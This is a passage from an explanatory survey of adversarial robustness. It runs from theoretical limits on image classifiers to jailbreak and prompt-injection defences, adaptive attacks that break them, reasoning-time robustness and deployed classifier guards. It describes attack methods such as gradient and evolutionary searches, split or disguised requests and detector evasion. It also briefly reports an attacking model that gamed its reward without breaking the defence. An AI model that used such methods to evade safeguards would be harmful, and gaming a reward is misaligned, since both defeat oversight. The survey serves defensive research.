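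Their theorem uses a strict definition of hardness, in which one attack has to defeat every efficient learner, so milder kinds of hardness remain possible. It also counts an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows as a fixed power of d, even if nobody could run it in practice. The estimated 10³⁰ operations for human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would be impractical whether or not the algorithm met this definition.

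### The size of network needed to fit data smoothly

A robust classifier's score must not change too quickly as its input changes. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smoothness of this kind takes a very large network. Suppose a network with p weights fits n noisy training examples of dimension d more closely than the noise should allow. Then its Lipschitz constant K is at least about

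√(nd/p).

With n weights, the network can fit the examples, but K is about √d. Keeping K constant takes about n × d weights.

The proof starts with a single function chosen before anyone sees the data. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that it matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/K²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For at least one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, p must be at least about nd/K², which rearranges to the formula above.

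Applying this to real images requires a guess at their effective dimension, which is much lower than the number of pixels. Bubeck and Sellke called their estimates highly speculative. For handwritten digits, they predicted that a robust network needs 1 million to 10 million weights, while in Mądry and colleagues' experiments robustness improved between about 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, they predicted at least 10 billion to 100 billion weights, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Even the two-billion-weight certified networks of 2026 are below the predicted minimum, so the estimate remains largely untested.

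Meeting the requirement doesn't make a network robust on new images, because the theorem only concerns how smoothly a network fits its training data. For the original CIFAR-10 training set, the requirement of n × d is about 154 million weights. The record network of 2024 has more than twice as many and is still far from robust, though its much larger artificial training set would raise the requirement. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that robustness on new data can require a network whose size is exponential in the dimension of the data.

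The bound also depends on the data distribution. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a version for arbitrary bounded data, but it only shows that K is at least about √(n/p), without the factor of d.

### The range of images a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied a network's "perceptual manifold" for a category, which is the set of all images that the network assigns to that category with more than 90% confidence. To sample the set for "cat", they started with an image of random noise, followed the gradient until the network's confidence in that label passed 90%, and repeated this with new noise.

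They measured how widely the samples vary with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λs are the variances along D perpendicular directions. The ratio is D if the samples vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary in only one.

The ratio, an estimate of dimension, was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs in a category. Another estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Images sampled from the network's "cat" category look like noise to a person. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network classifies exponentially many images as cats that no person would. If these images fill almost the whole space, every photograph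 of a dog has one close by, and an attacker can reach it with a small change.

The same pattern appeared in larger models. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the ratio exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was just as high when the caption was gibberish.

The team then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and a random image was further from those sets, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce the dimension. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. The ratio was lower in a few of their categories, such as 80 for deer in one network, and some of the samples from those categories looked like recognisable animals.

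This correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes the vulnerability, because adversarial training might reduce each separately. The team did not test whether lowering the dimension directly improves robustness. Their causal argument comes from a toy model that treats each category as a randomly placed ellipsoid, a shape real categories may not have. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random point drops from about 500 to about 50.

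The sampling method may also account for part of the correlation. Each search starts from noise that varies in every direction. If the network accepts an image after a small change, the sample keeps most of that variation, so a short distance to the set tends to produce a high ratio. A network's confidence changes continuously, so the set always has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense, and the figures are better understood as measures of how widely the samples spread.

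Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception", where misalignment means that an AI system fails to act on human intentions and values. They think getting good behaviour across exponentially many images and texts may be even harder than solving adversarial examples. They also expect language models to have a similar flaw, with exponentially many meaningless texts that lead to any given next word, but they did not measure this. Their comparison with alignment is a reasonable conjecture, but their experiments cover only image models.

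### What the explanations imply for further effort

The explanations lead to different forecasts for images, and some would apply to other properties too:

| Explanation | What it implies if it holds for photographs | Where else it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional geometry | Robustness is impossible | Tasks with a measure of distance between inputs |
| Trade-off with accuracy | High accuracy and robustness together are impossible | Tasks where an attacker can fake the best evidence |
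| Fragile features | Ordinary training won't work, and a training method must penalise them | Any behaviour trained for good average results |
| Too little data | A high price, possibly exponential | Any learned behaviour with an easy shortcut |
| Hard computation | A price nobody can pay | Any learned behaviour, in principle |
| Network size | A high price, with networks up to d times larger | Tasks with a measure of distance between inputs |
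| High-dimensional categories | A missing idea, namely how to shrink the accepted set | Possibly language models, but untested |

For images, the view that robustness is impossible is the least convincing, because people recognise most of the altered pictures. The record best fits the view that robustness is achievable but requires very large amounts of data and very large networks, since robust accuracy has risen with both, but slowly. It is hard to test whether the field is missing an idea. Degwekar and colleagues' argument makes this plausible, but a decade of research has not produced such an idea.

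The fragile-features explanation extends most easily to other behaviour, because ordinary training for honesty or harmlessness also rewards a model for using any clue that works on the training examples, including clues that an attacker can fake. The best argument against impossibility is that small changes to a picture rarely fool people. That argument is harder to extend, because people resist deception and manipulation less reliably.

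## Jailbreak and prompt-injection defences under adaptive attack

A language model receives its developer's rules, its user's request and any documents it has fetched as one sequence of tokens. It has to learn which parts of the sequence are instructions, which are only material to work on, and which requests to refuse. Jailbreaks and prompt injections exploit mistakes in what it has learned. Researchers have published many defences against them, often reporting that attacks almost never succeeded. As with image classifiers, most of those reports relied on attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested.

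### How the defences work

The first defence in most commercial models is refusal training. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or have people compare pairs of answers and reward the model for giving the kind they prefer. The model learns to refuse requests like those in its training data, so attackers look for wordings that the training did not cover. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, measured the effect of such rewording on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Llama 3 8B, a small open model with refusal training, complied with 12.4% of the plain requests and 44.5% of them after a gradient-guided search had added text.

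Defensive prompts leave the model unchanged and add text around its input. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted document, so that the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO searches for the protective wording that blocks the most attacks in a prepared collection.

Other developers train the model on attacks. This method, adversarial training, held up best among image defences, but it is much harder to apply to text. Mądry and colleagues needed seven gradient steps to produce a fresh attack on an image. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't adjust it by small amounts. A standard gradient-guided search for 20 tokens tries 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in total. Many developers therefore train on attacks prepared in advance. StruQ and Meta SecAlign,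 for example, teach a model to ignore instructions planted in documents.

Training against one kind of attack may do little against others. Zou and colleagues' comparison includes a version of the open model Mistral 7B trained against the gradient-guided search. The search succeeded on 7.8% of requests to this version and 88.7% of requests to the ordinary model. Two attacks in which another language model rewrites the request still succeeded on 59.9% and 68.7% of requests to the trained version. The training also lowered the model's score on a ten-point test of conversation from 7.60 to 6.00.

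Zou and colleagues tried to avoid anticipating attacks at all. Their method, circuit breakers, changes a model's representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. They reasoned that a harmful answer should pass through similar internal states whatever prompt produced it. Training starts from two copies of the model, one frozen and one adjustable, and minimises

c₁ · max(0, cos(r(h), r′(h))) + c₂ · ‖r(b) − r′(b)‖.

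Here h is harmful text, b is harmless text, and r and r′ are the representations in the frozen and adjustable copies. The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term therefore pushes the adjustable copy's representation of harmful text away from the original direction, which disrupts the harmful answer as the model writes it. The second term keeps the representation of harmless text close to the original. On Llama 3 8B, average compliance over ten tests, nine of which involved an attack, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of ability.

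Add-on detectors are separate models that read the main model's inputs or outputs and block suspicious ones. Hidden test signals rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring a document. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it probably followed an instruction in the document instead. MELON runs an AI agent twice on the same document, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent takes the same action both times, the document must have prompted it.

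### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025 and then at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer-security conference. They had four kinds of attack and chose the ones they thought most likely to work on each defence:

- A gradient-guided search picks replacement tokens. The team found this unreliable for text and used it only on RPO.
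- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model proposes inputs, receives a score for each, and updates its weights towards what worked. It also gets the part of the defence's paper that describes the method.
- In an evolutionary search, one language model rewrites the most promising inputs so far and another grades the results, for up to 800 queries per case.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

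Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated assistant that handles messages, files and travel bookings. A program checks whether the assistant carries out the planted instructions. The results for one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, show how far a fixed attack can mislead:

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the evolutionary search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
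| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Meta SecAlign is a separately trained model, so it doesn't appear in the table. Its reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, which the search raised to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ and on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers. It succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, and the gradient-guided search succeeded on 96%. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time.

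PIGuard did best, but with it in place the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, so some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking too much. Nasr and colleagues doubted that the detectors would keep even this advantage once tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. The search succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence in 75% of cases, a lower rate than against Gemini 2.5 Pro with any defence in the table except PIGuard. Spotlighting lowered the rate for GPT-5 Mini to 47%. The team believed that a larger search budget would raise these rates too, but did not test this.

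People and the search attacked the same defended or undefended models in 29 cases. At least one person succeeded in every case, the search succeeded in 69%, and the fixed attack never worked. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a case while the search had a single run, and its results varied a lot between runs. Three people tried all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

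### What the generous assumptions change

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who knows how the defence works and, for detectors, sees the confidence score behind each decision. Many real attackers would have none of these advantages. The team wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so the success rates do not estimate how often ordinary attackers would succeed. The rates are also not a basis for ranking the twelve defences, because the tests differed.

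However, the assumptions matter less than they might seem to. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, its first success typically took 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. Against MELON on another model, it succeeded in 76% of cases with no knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge. The competitors did not know which defences they faced, if any, but they could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions.

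A defence that eventually fails can still make attacks harder. MELON cut the share of competitors' attempts that worked against a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, but for GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4%. These shares are only a rough guide to difficulty, because competitors earned more for shorter attacks and often resubmitted shortened versions of attacks that had already worked.

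The team left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the team's attacks could not succeed against them in most of the chosen tasks. These designs prevent the attacker from influencing the decision instead of relying on training the model to resist.

### Earlier breaks of the same defences

Circuit breakers had already failed a different test within weeks of their publication. Schwinn and Geisler repeated one of the original experiments in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In this experiment, the attacker feeds the model arbitrary numbers in place of words. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% on two models. Schwinn and Geisler changed the attack's update rule and starting point and checked several answers per request, which raised the success rate to 100% on both. Only someone who runs the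 model on their own computer can attack it this way, so the result did not show that ordinary text would work. The reinforcement-learning attack in 2025 used ordinary text.

Designers had mostly tested jailbreak defences on single messages, and attacks that unfold over a conversation exposed a similar gap. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compares expert human attackers with six automated attacks on four defences. The human attackers succeeded far more often, and the team collected 537 conversations that ended in a jailbreak.

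In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences, including detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of untrusted text and training on attacks. They used 100 test cases and two agents built on small open models. Without a defence, ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time on one agent and 9% on the other. Most of the defences lowered the 56% rate, in one case to 12%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence tested on either agent.

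One detector in that study flagged 61% of the original attacks. When attackers searched for inputs that would mislead both the agent and the detector, the detection rate fell to 1% on one agent and 10% on the other. Carlini and Wagner had evaded image detectors in a similar way in 2017. The attackers had full access to the models. The study's main comparison also gives no figure for adaptive attacks on the undefended agents, so it doesn't show whether any defence made attacks harder.

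### Repairs from 2026

Later defences often monitor the model's internals for signs of an attack. JBShield measures two internal signals, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are high, so an attacker can evade it by keeping either one low. Its designers reported that gradient-guided attacks never succeeded against it on Llama 3 8B, even when the attacks aimed to weaken the harmful-content signal. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built a stronger attack that succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, and 53.4% in the setting where it worked best.

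Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement. In many models, refusing depends largely on one direction in the internal activity, and gradient-guided attacks work by suppressing it. Their detector measures how closely a prompt's representation follows this direction at several layers and token positions, which gives a profile v of 15 numbers. It compares v with the average profile μ of known prompts using the Mahalanobis distance,

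d² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ),

where Σ records how the 15 numbers normally vary together. A deviation counts for more in a number that usually stays constant. To succeed, an attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping the whole profile normal, and these aims conflict. The strongest attack that Derya and Sunar designed with full knowledge of the detector succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

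Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, had similar results with four other detectors that read internal signals. They multiplied an attack's success rate against the model by the share of attacks the detector missed to get the chance of both. Averaged over the four detectors, this combined rate was 60% on one model and 88% on another. At each layer, their own detector ranks a set of reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt. Harmless prompts stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful ones and drift towards harmless ones. The strongest attack against this detector worked on the first model 72% of the time and escaped detection 24% of the time, a combined rate of 17%. On the second model, the combined rate was 13%.

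Both repairs make attacks harder in their designers' own tests, but so did many defences that were later broken. Derya and Sunar used one small model and one family of attacks, and Zhang and colleagues ran their adaptive tests on two models from 2023. The ranking step in the second detector is a particular concern because it has no useful gradient, so the attackers used a smooth substitute. Several image defences with a similar obstacle were broken once somebody found a better substitute.

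Sensitive words can also make detectors flag harmless prompts. When Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on harmless questions that mention crime or violence, one detector flagged 55% of them, compared with 4% of ordinary prompts. Adding such questions to its training data reduced the 55% to 26%. For several other detectors, the same training also let more real attacks through.

### Defences that keep learning

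A fixed defence gives an attacker time to find its weak points. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 reduced one recent model's compliance with plain harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%. The filter helped much less when automated attackers could revise their prompts after each answer. It lowered one attack's success rate from 98% to 97.9% and another's from 50% to 39.9%.

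In Le and colleagues' alternative, a judge model reviews the agent's actions after each task. If the agent caused harm, the system writes a short rule about what to check next time. It adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions for later tasks. With this defence, the same two attacks succeeded 17.8% and 7.8% of the time. On two other open models from 2026, which resisted the attacks better even without the defence, the rates were between 7.1% and 10.5%.

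The system learns from an attack only after it has succeeded and the judge has detected it, so it offers little protection when one successful attack is enough to cause the harm.

The strongest models also look much safer if the attacker gets only one try. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attackers could see earlier answers, while the defending model treated each message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first message and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. The 15-round rate was 8.3% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both since replaced by newer models. Such averages can hide a serious weakness. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus but only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. Three attacking models together found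 up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker is likely to miss many.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In a 2024 talk, Carlini summed up work on adversarial machine learning as "over 9,000 papers in ten years" that "got nowhere". Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, argue that language models have made the situation worse because the problems are now harder to define, solve and evaluate.

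Jailbreaks are hard to define, partly because there is no limit on the prompts an attacker can use and "harmful" has no precise boundary. Counting every prompt that produces harmful text as an attack would also include asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplies, which reveals no new weakness. Prompt injection is better defined, since a program can check whether an agent sent a forbidden email, but an agent may take many steps that the researcher cannot observe.

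Rando and colleagues describe gradient-guided search, which works very well on images, as close to random for text, where people still find the best attacks. A defender who can't generate strong attacks automatically can't train against them either. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the weakness of automated attacks also removes a useful check on a test's quality. Unlike unlimited attacks on images, automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limits and no defence, so a failed attack is much harder to interpret.

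Evaluations usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is useless. An attack can also make the judge give the wrong verdict, and a defence that filters outputs in the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly without stopping the attacks that both miss. Nasr and colleagues checked every reported attack by hand because their reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes learned to get a high score without breaking the defence. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

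Rando and colleagues answer four opposing views:

- The field may look worse only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that this may explain the change, but they see no prospect of solving the vague problems if researchers can't solve the precise ones.
- Jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image errors, because some outputs are wrong in every context. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a request into harmless-looking parts.
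- Layers of safeguards might make failures rare enough. They agree that these protect users, but warn that complex, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.
- Newer models are harder to attack, so the field may already be making progress. They accept this for typical attacks but see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

The results since 2025 mostly support that last distinction. Models from the same year differ widely in how well they resist the same attack, and some repairs multiply the work an attacker has to do, so it is too strong to say there has been "no progress" in making attacks harder. But none of these defences comes with a proof, and adaptive attacks still get through all of them some of the time. Rando and colleagues recommend that a paper either demonstrate a real danger or study a small, exactly defined problem. Schwinn and colleagues similarly suggest measuring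 one kind of harm at a time, on models that anyone can download.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave attackers control of part of the input to two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model answer 42 to an arithmetic question. In another, a web page contained instructions to output a particular word. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained them against the attacks. The extra reasoning also improved ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it.

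Harmful requests were an exception, as attackers kept finding phrasings that left it unclear whether an answer broke the rules, and more reasoning did not reliably stop them. Zaremba and colleagues explained that reasoning can help a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case, but only if the rule exists and the model knows it and can tell instructions from data. They also found an attack that works by getting the model to reason less.

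In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the test on 12 open models, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. It also got better at protecting a secret contained in its instructions, with its success rate rising from about 60% to 80%. On harmful requests, longer reasoning again made little difference. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the gains might shrink against an attacker who adapts.

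Longer reasoning can even be a weakness if the attacker can read it. Suppose each token has at least a small probability p of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before. Over L tokens, the probability of at least one leak is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, one model kept the planted instruction's content out of its reasoning in about 90% of cases at first, but in fewer than 20% as the reasoning grew longer. Hiding the reasoning removes much of the danger, though attackers can sometimes extract it. A model that uses tools while it reasons may also act on a bad step before it reaches an answer.

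*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that the results are uneven because extra reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. In its experiments, extra reasoning helped models that were already fairly robust much more than weak ones, and training on attacked data increased the benefit. If that holds generally, developers can't substitute extra reasoning for training against attacks.

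In a small test within Nasr and colleagues' competition, people attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash on five tasks without an added defence, both in its ordinary version and in one that could reason for up to 16,000 tokens. Reasoning lowered the share of successful attempts on two tasks, in one case from 28.8% to 10.7%, but the share rose on the other three, most sharply from 2.9% to 12.8%.

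## Classifier guards on deployed models

Nasr and colleagues got most of their adaptive attacks past every add-on detector they tested. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can build a stronger defence than the designers of those detectors could, because it can surround the model with several classifiers, keep their details secret, retrain them when somebody reports an attack, and close the accounts of repeat attackers. It can also concentrate its spending on a few dangerous subjects, mainly cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. These classifier guards are the best evidence so far that investment can make a learned system harder to misuse.

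Developers mainly want the guards to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden requests in a subject without being redesigned each time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Designing a new jailbreak for each exchange would soon become an enormous amount of work, but an attacker with a universal jailbreak only has to design one.

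### From written rules to a trained guard

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a guard made of two classifiers, one that screens the user's prompt and one that screens the model's answer. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of rules that divides content into allowed and forbidden classes. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic's language model, Claude, then writes many prompts and answers in every class. The developers translate these into other languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They train both classifiers on the results, along with harmless questions from a contractor, which help reduce false alarms.

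With synthetic training data, the developers don't have to wait for real attackers to supply examples. They can respond to a new kind of attack by changing the rules, generating more data and retraining.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power to be practical.

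An updated version needed much less compute. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against the guarded one. The guard raised the refusal rate for ordinary users by 0.38 percentage points and the compute required by 23.7%. The evaluation was static, and about 440 of the prompts still worked against the guarded model.

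In February 2025, Anthropic opened the updated version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them using a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that the 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total.

The demonstration was easier for attackers than real life in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, but somebody making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have retrained them or investigated users who kept triggering them. Even so, participants found a universal jailbreak for the practical version in less than a week, whereas the prototype had gone 3,000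 hours without one.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that later testing exposed in this design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking text to get it past the first classifier. They could also have the model disguise its answer, which the second classifier might not detect because it received only the answer. Such attacks often make the model less useful. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between these results suggests that attackers could find versions that impair the model less.

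Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt while the model is still writing. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the request for the disguise. The exchange classifier alone took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the team put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one screens all traffic and passes about 10% to the exchange classifier. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

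The final version uses an even cheaper first screen, a linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of the internal numbers that the main model computes anyway for each token:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b.

Here aₜ is the list of internal numbers at token t, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high score zₜ means the exchange looks harmful. In an example for an open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

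Training the probe is difficult because each label describes a whole exchange. The same harmless opening can lead to a harmful answer in one exchange and a harmless one in another, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the opening. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the average score. A position with an average score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in the training error. The averaging also prevents a single odd word from triggering the guard.

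In use, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The guard then makes its decision from a combined score:

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the probe with the separate classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agree more often, so adding a second one helps less.

Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack each version. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

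| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaks | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Four attacks on the oldest system worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. One attack on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and took 100 hours to find. Participants in the paid programme found no such attack on the third system, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious break, which took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions.

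The cost reduction is the clearest improvement. The evidence for greater security is weaker because serious breaks are so rare. The final version had one in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, and if the attempts were independent, there would be a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The final version's result could be partly luck. The team also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

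### Government tests

Anthropic designed these tests of its own product, so outside results are a useful check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks leading models and works with their developers to fix the weaknesses it finds. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* compares two models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

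Davies attributed the improvement to deliberate investment in classifiers and training. In a competition that the institute helped run, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, although some researchers had expected models to resist jailbreaks better simply by becoming more intelligent.

The protection also varied by type of harm and by developer. On one model, the team took about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours across different developers' latest models. Despite the investment, the team had broken every model it had tested by the time of the talk, and Davies expected attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improved.

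In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI described the safeguards on its next model family, GPT-5.6, as its most robust yet. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, classifiers track the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text shown to the user while another model checks it. A separate two-stage monitor scans every conversation, first for dangerous subjects and then for content that breaks the rules.

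OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the guard's blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the guard on, it completed 10.0%, and after OpenAI improved the guard, it completed none.

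That zero applies to only one attack. The UK institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI changed the guard in response to its reports. In every round the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as developing software that exploits a vulnerability, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

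Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An attacker with an ordinary account would probably need longer, though nobody has measured how much longer.

On a set of difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system detected 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity content. If each exchange had the same independent chance of detection, ten dangerous exchanges in a row would all escape with probability 0.194¹⁰, less than one in ten million. But a universal jailbreak that hides the first exchange is likely to hide the others too, so the chances are not independent and a long chain of steps adds little protection.

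### What it costs to find a jailbreak

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on models from four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Its team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced attacker. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 forbidden requests in any one of five subjects. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and continued only with those that worked on at least half.

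| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower limits, so somebody searching with FAR.AI's software would probably have to spend at least that much, if there is anything to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, warns that this is "not a certificate of safety".

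The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. The team checked its automatic grader against 600 answers labelled by people and found that the grader had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would seem to work on about 69% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The grader scored answers for detail and relevance, but nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

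The gap between the companies is much too large for grading errors to explain. Timm and colleagues credit the two stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which fits what Davies observed. They add that the weaker developers could adopt methods that others have already published and deployed. Releasing a newer model isn't enough by itself. Grok 4.5 eliminated the ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as its predecessor in the other four subjects.

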